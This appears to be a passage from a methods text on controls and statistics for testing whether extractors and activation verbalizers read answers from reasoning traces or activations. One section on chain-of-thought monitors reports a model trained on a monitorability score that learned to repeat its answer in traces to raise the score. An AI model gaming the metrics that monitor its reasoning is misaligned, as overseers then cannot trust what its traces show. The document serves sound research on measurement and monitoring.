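Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the labels in the next block. A label that the probe predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit to encode, and one predicted with probability 0.99 takes almost no bits. A probe that needs few examples to predict well therefore produces a short code.

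Results from ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, show why comparing code lengths can be better than comparing accuracies. A probe there got 96.3 percent of the random tags right but only 93.7 percent of the real ones. This can happen because a random tag depends only on the word, whereas a real tag can depend on the sentence. The code for the random tags was still much longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

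For a trained text extractor, the simplest equivalent is to train on 1, 10 and 100 percent of the pairs and plot the match rate on held-out questions. An extractor that can already read a trace should need only a few examples to learn the reply format, while learning which answers are typical should take more examples. But a model that can already solve the questions will also learn quickly, so a short code or a steep early curve isn't evidence against leakage.

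### Labels matched for position

A probe can also rely on a state's position in the trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built two controls for this. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks and saved the activations at every token of each trace. They copied each saved state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if that run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. A linear probe had to predict this label from the state.

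Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance by detecting only position. In the "origin" control, all the states at a given position receive the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn each position's success rate but not which states recover the answer.

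Mehrafarin and Konstas measure success by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity against origin | Within-position selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

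On average, the success rate at each position explains little of the probes' performance, but the amount varies widely between tasks. Llama's probes scored 0.921 on questions about the order of events and 0.879 on multistep arithmetic. Subtracting the published selectivities from these scores gives within-position control scores of about 0.57 and 0.70. Position therefore accounts for much more of the arithmetic result, even though the two probe scores are close.

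The within-position control also randomises which questions recover, so it cannot rule out a probe that detects only question difficulty. If every state from an easy question recovered and every state from a hard one failed, such a probe would score perfectly on the real labels and near chance on the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on questions it had not seen, which prevents it from memorising particular questions but not from detecting easy ones. Comparing the probe's scores only between states from the same question would remove difficulty as an explanation.

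Mehrafarin and Konstas's next experiment illustrates why it matters to hold out whole questions. For each question, they averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the direct run's activation towards the result. Llama's accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent, above the 69 percent it reached by reasoning. However, they had used each question's own answer key to sort its states. Accuracy stayed at 46 percent when they averaged the directions over a whole task, and a model that predicted the direction from the direct prompt alone didn't improve it either. They present the 85 percent as what Llama's activations could support, not as a method for new questions.

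A text extractor that is allowed to reply "not yet determined" can learn the same kind of shortcut. If most training traces settle on an answer at around 60 percent of their length, the extractor can withhold an answer from short texts and guess on long ones. Its curve will then rise at about 60 percent for any trace. To test for this, researchers can shuffle the target replies among questions at the same cut and train a copy of the extractor on the shuffled replies. If the copy starts answering at the same point as the real extractor, the timing of the rise is not evidence of reading. A good second test is to run the extractor on traces that settle unusually early or late.

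### Models that describe activations in words

Some extractors, called verbalizers, receive activations from a target model along with a question such as "What is the currency of this country?" and reply in ordinary language. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether these replies contain any information about the target model beyond the text it was given.

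One study tested two methods on six kinds of fact, such as which company makes a product. Both methods insert activations into a verbalizer, a language model that describes them in words. Patchscopes inserts a single activation and needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for a whole text and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. As a control, a copy of the same model without LIT's training received the original text and the question, but no activations.

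With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only control both averaged 64 percent, and Patchscopes averaged 38. With Ministral 8B, the control averaged 68 percent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. A system can therefore score well on this test without access to the target's activations. LIT still needed the activations to learn which country or product the text mentioned, but the test can't distinguish the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's.

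To separate the two, they invented 72 people and trained target models on 500 short texts about each. In one version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. A second version shuffles the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. A third uses invented names, countries and sports. The table gives the results for country of origin with Llama.

| Facts that the target learned | Facts used for scoring | Text-only control (%) | LIT (%) |
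|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | 36 | 72 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 2 | 3 |
| Shuffled | Plausible | – | 94 |
| Invented | Invented | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the target had learned that Aziz was French, but the verbalizer nearly always gave the country that the name suggests. The verbalizer never sees the text, so it had evidently recovered the name from the activations and answered from its own associations, which is extractor leakage.

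The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The target could name 86 percent of the invented countries when prompted, but the activations came from the sentence "My name is" followed by the name, and only from the first half of the network. The target may not have retrieved the country by that point in the network, in which case there was nothing for the verbalizer to read. A positive control would need activations known to contain the fact.

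The next experiment trained the verbalizer itself on facts about invented people. LIT's average score over six attributes rose to 24 percent when the target knew the facts, but it was 27 percent when the target had never learned them, so the activations can hardly have supplied the answers. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so always giving the most common one would score at least 10 percent. The verbalizer may have learned facts about particular people, or only which values were common.

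Patchscopes also benefited from its scoring rule, which counts it as correct if any of its 32 outputs contains the answer. On the shuffled facts, it scored 27 percent for favourite board game. A model that wasn't given the activations scored 19 percent when it also had 32 attempts, so repeated guessing could account for most of Patchscopes' score. A control should always get as many attempts as the extractor.

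These failures may not apply to every activation reader. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained readers on several mixtures of data and also tested them on facts that researchers had trained into the target. With Qwen3-8B, the untrained model and a reader trained on only one kind of data both did poorly, but a reader trained on a broader mixture did much better. The gains extended to identifying a secret word that the target had learned to hide, which is harder to guess than a country. A positive control should use the same question format as the main test, because the targets themselves correctly answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about the invented people but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions.

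### Training a question-only twin

The experiments with Ministral show why an untrained control can be misleading. LIT named the correct country every time on the plausible facts but only 1 percent of the time on the shuffled facts, so it had been guessing from the names. The untrained text-only control scored 3 percent on the plausible facts, and without the shuffled facts a researcher could easily have attributed LIT's higher score to the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues explain that the control usually refused to answer or exceeded the 20-token limit, whereas training had taught LIT to reply briefly.

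A better control is a question-only twin of the extractor. Researchers train the same starting model on the same questions and target answers, for the same number of steps, but without the traces. The twin can learn the reply format, the common answers and which answers are typical for each type of question, and it can get better at solving the questions. Researchers then test the twin and the extractor on the same held-out questions.

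Giving the trained extractor an empty trace is not a substitute for the twin. The extractor never saw an empty trace in training and may reply with nonsense, which would make real traces look more useful than they are. Suppose a trained extractor matches the reasoner on 78 percent of half traces. Without a trace, the untrained model matches on 20 percent of the questions, the trained extractor on 12 percent, and the twin on 55 percent. The lift is 58 points over the untrained model and 66 over the trained extractor with an empty trace, but only 23 over the twin.

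The twin may overstate leakage, because it had to learn to solve the questions while the extractor could learn to copy answers. Training can also make a control worse. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues built something close to a twin by training Llama on LIT's question-and-answer data with text in place of activations. They tested it on text that another model had reconstructed from the target's activations. The trained Llama averaged 54 percent over the six kinds of fact, while an untrained Llama given the same text averaged 64 and LIT averaged 61 on activations from the same layer. Researchers should report scores for both the twin and the untrained reader, and calculate the lift over the higher one.

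### Answers that only the reasoner could supply

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues propose testing verbalizers on knowledge that only the target has. Researchers can train the facts into the target or choose events from after the verbalizer's training cutoff. The equivalent for a text extractor is to train the reasoner on invented facts and collect traces that use them. If the reasoner writes that a traveller from Veloria must pay in an invented currency, the extractor can learn the currency only from the trace.

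With ordinary open-ended questions, researchers can instead keep some answers out of training. They might choose 100 numbers at random, remove every training question with one of those answers, and test the extractor on the removed questions. An extractor that reads the trace should do about as well on these as on other held-out questions of similar difficulty. A clear drop would suggest that it had been choosing from answers it saw in training. An extractor that solves the questions would also pass, so researchers need to run the same test on the twin. This method doesn't work for option letters, because an extractor that never saw "D" in training would learn not to give it. Shuffling the options for each question at least stops the extractor from gaining by guessing the letters that are most often correct.

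They also propose collecting cases in which the target and the verbalizer answer the same input differently, then checking whether the activations change the verbalizer's answer. For a trained text extractor, the cases to check are those where the twin's answer differs from the reasoner's. The comparison uses the twin rather than an untrained reader because an untrained reader's answer wouldn't reflect what training taught the extractor to expect.

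## Calculating how much signal survives

Researchers have to convert the number of matches under each control into an estimate of what the trace contributed. The invented example below has 400 partial traces, each from a different open-ended question. The table shows how often the extractor's answer matches the reasoner's final answer.

| Given to the extractor | All 400 traces | 160 traces that state the answer | 240 traces that do not |
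|---|---|---|---|
| Question and trace | 272 | 152 | 120 |
| Question only | 164 | 64 | 100 |
| Question and masked trace | 220 | 100 | 120 |
| Question and a trace from another question | 156 | – | – |

The extractor matches 164 of the 400 questions without the trace. With the trace, it matches 156 of those 164 and 116 of the other 236. A weaker extractor matches 24 questions without the trace and 228 with it.

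### Lift and the room for improvement

Let T be the match rate with the trace and Q the question-only match rate. Then

lift = T − Q.

The lift is 68 − 41 = 27 points for the stronger extractor and 57 − 6 = 51 points for the weaker one. The weaker extractor seems to get almost twice as much from the same traces, but it also had more to gain. The question-only reader left 94 points of room for the weaker extractor and 59 for the stronger one. Dividing by the room gives

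share of the room = (T − Q) / (1 − Q).

The trace removes 108/236, or 46 percent, of the stronger extractor's misses and 204/376, or 54 percent, of the weaker one's. These shares are much closer than the raw lifts.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and calls it "normalized simulatability gain". A model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. For 18 models, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the room for improvement. Copying is less of a problem in this design because the explanation is about a different question.

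Mayne and colleagues warn that the share becomes unstable when there is little room for improvement. If an extractor matches 380 of 400 questions on its own, only 20 remain, so each additional match adds five percentage points to its share.

The formula also assumes that a perfect reader would match every time, but it can't at cuts where continuations reach different answers. If the maximum estimated from the continuations is 90 percent, researchers can replace the 1 in the formula with 0.90. The stronger extractor's share is then 27/49, or 55 percent.

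The lift over traces from other questions is 29 points, but two of those points come from those traces lowering the extractor's score. Gap recovery and selectivity leave out the question-only score, so they can't replace the lift.

The choice of questions also affects the room. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's outputs, half of which were correct. A model that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. On several datasets, models scored above 70 percent without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have matched at least 40 percent of its errors. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

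Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the classifier is wrong, which in a partial-trace study means more questions that the reasoner got wrong. In the earlier example with 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, the extractor that ignored the trace matched 73 percent, so reading the trace could add at most 27 points. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, it would match 90 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones, or 47.5 percent overall, and reading the trace could add up to 52.5 points. Researchers must then weight the two groups back to their original sizes before reporting a lift for the whole test.

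### Where the 27 points come from

The average lift obscures a large difference between the two groups of traces. The lift is (152 − 64)/160, or 55 points, when the trace states the answer, and (120 − 100)/240, or 8.3 points, when it doesn't. The extractor can solve about 40 percent of the questions in each group without the trace, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap in lift.

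The trace adds 108 matches. Masking removes 52 of them, which shows that the extractor needed the stated answer in those cases. Another 36 survive masking even though their traces state the answer, so the extractor may have inferred these answers, or the mask may have missed something. The last 20 come from traces that never state the answer.

The extractor matched 120 of the traces without a stated answer, but it could match 100 with no trace, so most of these matches are weak evidence about the reasoner. If these matches come mainly from traces cut early, a curve of raw match rates would make the reasoner seem to settle on its answer much sooner than the evidence supports.

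However, the 8.3 points don't measure how much information those 240 traces contain. The weaker extractor matched 228 traces, and only 160 state the answer, so at least 68 of its matches came from the 240 that don't. It could match at most 24 of those 240 on its own, so its lift there is at least 44/240, or 18 points, more than twice the stronger extractor's. The traces may contain useful partial work that the stronger extractor didn't need, or the search for stated answers may have missed some. Reading the 68 or more matched traces would show which.

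### The swap between two runs

The same-question swap gives a separate estimate for the stronger extractor. Suppose researchers run it on 100 questions, supplying one of the two traces at random for each. The extractor gives the supplied trace's answer in 62 cases, the other run's answer in 14, and neither in 24.

An extractor that ignored the traces would match the supplied run and the other run about equally often, because the choice between them was random. The difference of 48 points (62 − 14) therefore estimates how much the supplied trace changes the extractor's answers. A standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 34 to 62 points.

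This can be larger than the 27-point lift because the swap also counts answers that the extractor read but could have worked out on its own. The swap covers only questions where the reasoner's answer varies. The 24 replies that match neither run need checking, since they could be the extractor's own answers, copied intermediate results or "not yet determined".

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

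Research on explanations used the idea of lift before partial-trace studies did. A simulatability score measures how much better an observer predicts a model's output from the input and explanation together than from the input alone. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a control for leaking explanations, which they define as those from which the observer correctly predicts the model's output without seeing the input.

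For example *i*, let x be the input, e the explanation and ŷ the model's output. Let 1[ŷ | …] be 1 if the observer predicts ŷ correctly from what follows the bar, and 0 otherwise. Then

kᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | eᵢ],

LAS₀ = the average of 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ] over examples with kᵢ = 0,

LAS₁ = the same average over examples with kᵢ = 1,

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

A trace "leaks" in this sense if an extractor can report the answer from the trace alone. In a study of the current answer, that would usually count as successful reading. Leaking the answer isn't quite the same as stating it. A reader might guess 15 from "84 pencils, and the pupils take 69" without seeing the question, even though 15 doesn't appear there. A trace that mentions 5, 15 and 84 states the answer, but a reader may not be able to pick it out.

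Giving both groups equal weight stops the larger one from dominating, but it can make the score unstable. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97 percent of human explanations leaked, so the remaining 3 percent determined half of the score. One system's explanations had an LAS of −15.8 points on this test, even though the observer was right 93.7 percent of the time with them. The score was negative because the non-leaking explanations misled the observer.

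If we split the invented example by stated answers, the equal-weight average of the two lifts is (55 + 8.3)/2, or 31.7 points. This exceeds the actual lift of 27 because the 160 traces with the larger lift count as much as the 240 with the smaller one. Reporting both lifts with the number of traces in each group is clearer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, which could easily happen with complete traces.

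Whether an explanation leaks also depends on the observer. Hase and colleagues used a T5 language model as the observer, then played its role themselves on 600 examples. The model missed 87 of the 428 explanations that they found to leak. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions from the explanation alone in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. The participants chose the correct option on 43 percent of questions with one set of explanations and 78 percent with another.

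Sun and colleagues also sorted 1,221 explanations by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge. Of the 629 that leaked the answer, 82 added knowledge, compared with 59 of the 592 that didn't leak it. Whether an explanation leaks the answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it adds knowledge, and the same may be true of traces that state their answer.

### The gain in log probability

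Match rates record only whether the extractor gave the target answer. If researchers can read or estimate its probabilities, they can also measure how much the trace changed the probability of that answer. If *a* is the reasoner's current answer, or the final answer standing in for it,

gain = log₂ p(*a* | question, trace) − log₂ p(*a* | question).

A gain of one bit means that the trace doubled the probability.

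This measure can detect an effect on questions that the extractor already answers correctly alone. If the trace raises the probability of 15 from 0.70 to 0.98, the extractor's most likely answer stays the same, so the lift is zero, but the gain is 0.49 bits. But a few unlikely answers can dominate the average gain. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.064 gives a gain of six bits, even though the extractor will still rarely report that answer, so researchers should also report the median gain and the match rates.

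Copied answers raise the gain just as inferred ones do. Jiang and colleagues measured a similar gain on true-or-false questions, with models trained to use explanations. Human explanations gave an average gain of 0.121, and adding a sentence such as "The answer is True" raised it to 0.673. If they used natural logarithms, an explanation can add at most about 0.69 to an even guess between two answers, so adding that sentence brought the gain close to its maximum.

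They then trained the model to disregard wording that gives away the answer, which brought the two scores to 0.115 and 0.119. *REV* (2022) tries to remove the same effect by subtracting the information in a "vacuous" explanation that only combines the question and answer. Both corrections suit studies of how good an explanation is. In a study of the current answer, copying counts as reading, so researchers should keep the uncorrected gain and report the gain on masked traces beside it.

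### Conditional information and the prompt-only monitor

If the probabilities were the reasoner's true ones, the average gain over its traces and final answers would equal the conditional mutual information between them:

I(Z; O | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z).

X is the question, Z the trace and O the final answer. H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about O.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply this to monitors that read traces to detect misbehaviour. Their baseline is a prompt-only monitor, which makes its prediction from the prompt without the trace, just as a question-only reader does. They define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the trace minus that of the best possible prompt-only monitor. If Y is the property of the output that the monitor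 looks for, they prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

For an extractor, Y is the final answer itself. An uplift of 0.27 would require at least 0.27²/2 ≈ 0.036 nats of information (about 0.05 bits). This is so little that the inequality will rarely rule anything out.

The inequality also doesn't apply directly to a measured lift, because real extractors are not the best possible monitors. The best prompt-only monitor uses the reasoner's true answer frequencies for each question. If the reasoner always answers the pencil problem with 15, this monitor is always right, and I(Z; O | X) is zero even when "15" is written plainly in the trace. An extractor that can't do the multiplication would still be much more accurate with that trace than without it.

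Jiang and colleagues use conditional V-information, which replaces the true probabilities with the best predictions available to a limited class of readers. By this measure, a trace can contain usable information even when I(Z; O | X) is zero. Lift and the gain in log probability are closer to this quantity, so researchers should report them as results for a particular extractor, not as the amount of information in the trace.

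Anwar and colleagues estimate I(Z; O | X) with a different baseline, an output's average probability across 16 traces for the same prompt. They compare this average with the output's probability given its own trace. The method resembles the same-question swap because the baseline uses other runs. A stated answer adds little to the estimate if the other traces lead to the same answer. Since the average includes the output's own trace, the estimate for one output can't exceed log₂ 16, or four bits.

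They checked whether a model could raise this score by repeating its answer. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with the score as a reward, and in one condition told the model that the evaluator favours reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8 to 55.1 percent, while the average score rose only from 0.051 to 0.064. They don't consider the difference in score meaningful, though it is an increase of about a quarter.

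### Equivalent open-ended answers

An open-ended answer can be written in many ways, so the probability of one exact string can be misleading. In the invented figures below, the trace makes the right answer more likely and also changes how the extractor writes it.

| Reply | Probability with the question only | Probability with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| "15" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "fifteen" | 0.02 | 0.25 |
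| "15 pencils" | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.90 |

If researchers score only "15", the gain is log₂(0.60/0.10), or 2.6 bits. The probability of the whole group rises from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 1.6 bits, so the extra bit in the score for "15" comes from the change in format.

One way to score a group is to list the likely forms and add up their probabilities. The probability of a form is the product of its token probabilities, including the token that ends the reply. Without that last token, the score for "15" would also include replies such as "150". The sum is a lower limit on the group's probability, because the list will probably omit some forms.

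The other way is to sample replies and count how many belong to the group. For answers in words, a language-model judge can decide whether two answers imply each other, but its prompt should include neither the trace nor the condition the reply came from. The same rules must apply in every condition. If no reply out of 20 belongs to the group, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined. Adding half a match to the count and one to the number of samples avoids this by making the estimate 0.5/21, or 0.024.

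With only a few samples, the gain depends heavily on this correction, so match rates are safer. Replies of "not yet determined" don't belong to any answer's group.

### Paired tests

The sign test that Garcia used is the exact form of McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where the result changes. In the invented example, the extractor gains 116 matches and loses 8. If the trace made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

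p = 2 × Σ C(124, k) / 2¹²⁴, summed from k = 0 to 8,

which is about 10⁻²⁵. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) prints the same calculation for a less extreme case, with 92 changes of which 29 go the less common way, and gets p = 0.0005. This exact form of the test is preferable when few results change. *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses it for fewer than 25 changes and an approximation otherwise.

The smaller lift of 8.3 points is also significant. The example doesn't give the number of losses among the 240 traces without a stated answer, but even if all eight were among them, 28 gains and 8 losses would give p = 0.001.

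Paired results also give narrower intervals. The 95 percent interval for the 27-point lift is about 22 to 32 points. If researchers treated the two match rates as coming from different sets of questions, it would be 20 to 34. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on shared questions and found that paired tests typically needed fewer than half as many questions as unpaired ones to detect the same difference.

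Researchers can use the formula in that paper to plan a study. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a lift of size d at the 5 percent significance level, the number of questions needed is about

N = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²,

where c is the share of questions on which the result changes. If 15 percent of results change, detecting a 5-point lift takes about 460 questions. The 240 traces without a stated answer would therefore be too few to detect such a lift reliably.

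In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends averaging the samples for each question before comparing scores, because treating every sample as a separate question would exaggerate the precision. In an example where difficulty varies evenly, taking four samples per question halves the variance of the estimated score, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because that can change what the model does.

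### Resampling by question

McNemar's test doesn't give an interval for the share of the room, which is a ratio. Bootstrap resampling does, and it also works for the gain in log probability:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from the 400, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the results for each question together, including every control, extractor and cut.
3. Recalculate the lift, the share of the room and any other score.
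4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

For the stronger extractor, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 38 to 52 percent of the room. The weaker extractor's 54 percent is just outside that range, but that estimate is uncertain too. To compare them, researchers should calculate the difference between the two shares in each resample, using the same questions for both extractors.

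If questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, researchers should resample whole groups. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### Repeating the calculation at each cut

A question-only reader gets no trace, so its score is the same at every cut. Subtracting that score from the match curve gives the lift curve, which is lower but has the same shape. The lift curve shows how much better the extractor scores with the trace than from the question alone, but it rises at the same cuts as the match curve.

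To learn why the curve rises, researchers need to repeat the split between traces that state the answer and traces that don't at each cut. Suppose the lift is 55 points for the first group and 8.3 points for the second at every cut. If 20 percent of traces state the answer at an early cut and 80 percent do at a late one, the average lift rises from 18 to 46 points. It rises because more traces contain an answer to copy, not because the extractor has become better at inferring answers from partial work.

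Masked and foreign traces need a new run at each cut because their text changes. The maximum possible score may also change as the reasoner settles on its answer, so if the share of the room is calculated from this maximum, the maximum needs to be re-estimated at each cut.

Cutting each of 400 traces at ten points gives 4,000 results, but from only 400 independent questions. The bootstrap accounts for this if it resamples whole questions, keeping all the cuts for each one together. Testing the ten cuts separately also gives ten chances of a false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10, the next smallest below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) combines this correction with exact McNemar tests and 10,000 bootstrap resamples by question in a study with 36 comparisons per benchmark.

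The correction matters most for claims about the first cut at which the trace helps. If the lift is significant at the 40 percent cut but not at the 30 percent cut, that doesn't show that the two lifts differ. The bootstrap can test the difference directly.

### Patterns of results

| Result | What it supports | Next control |
|---|---|---|
| High match rate, little or no lift | The extractor could have solved most questions itself. It may or may not be reading. | Same-question swap |
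| Low match rate, little or no lift | The traces may not contain an answer yet, or the extractor can't read them. | Positive control with complete traces |
| Large lift where the answer is stated, almost none elsewhere | The extractor mainly copies. The curve shows when the reasoner writes its answer down. | Traces that state a wrong answer |
| Much of the lift survives masking | The extractor infers answers from partial work, or the mask missed some. | Audit of the masked traces, then a shorter token limit |
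| Lift over a foreign trace but not over the question alone | The foreign trace lowered the score. The right trace added nothing measurable. | Same-question swap |
| Reports follow the supplied trace in the swap, but the lift is small | The extractor reads traces on questions that it could also solve. | The same swap at earlier cuts |
| The same answer for both traces in the swap | The extractor solves the question or corrects the reasoner. | Hide the question, or use a weaker extractor |
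| A weak extractor gains as large a share of the room as a strong one | The text makes the answer available without much ability to solve the question. | Masked traces with the weak extractor |
| A strong extractor gains a much larger share than a weak one | The strong extractor infers more, or the weak one can't follow the text. | Compare them on questions that neither can solve alone |
| Log probability rises but the matches don't change | The trace strengthens an answer that the extractor already favoured, or makes an unlikely answer less unlikely. | Check the size of the probabilities, then run the swap |
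| The average lift rises along the trace but stays level within each group | More traces state the answer at later cuts. | Masked traces at each cut |
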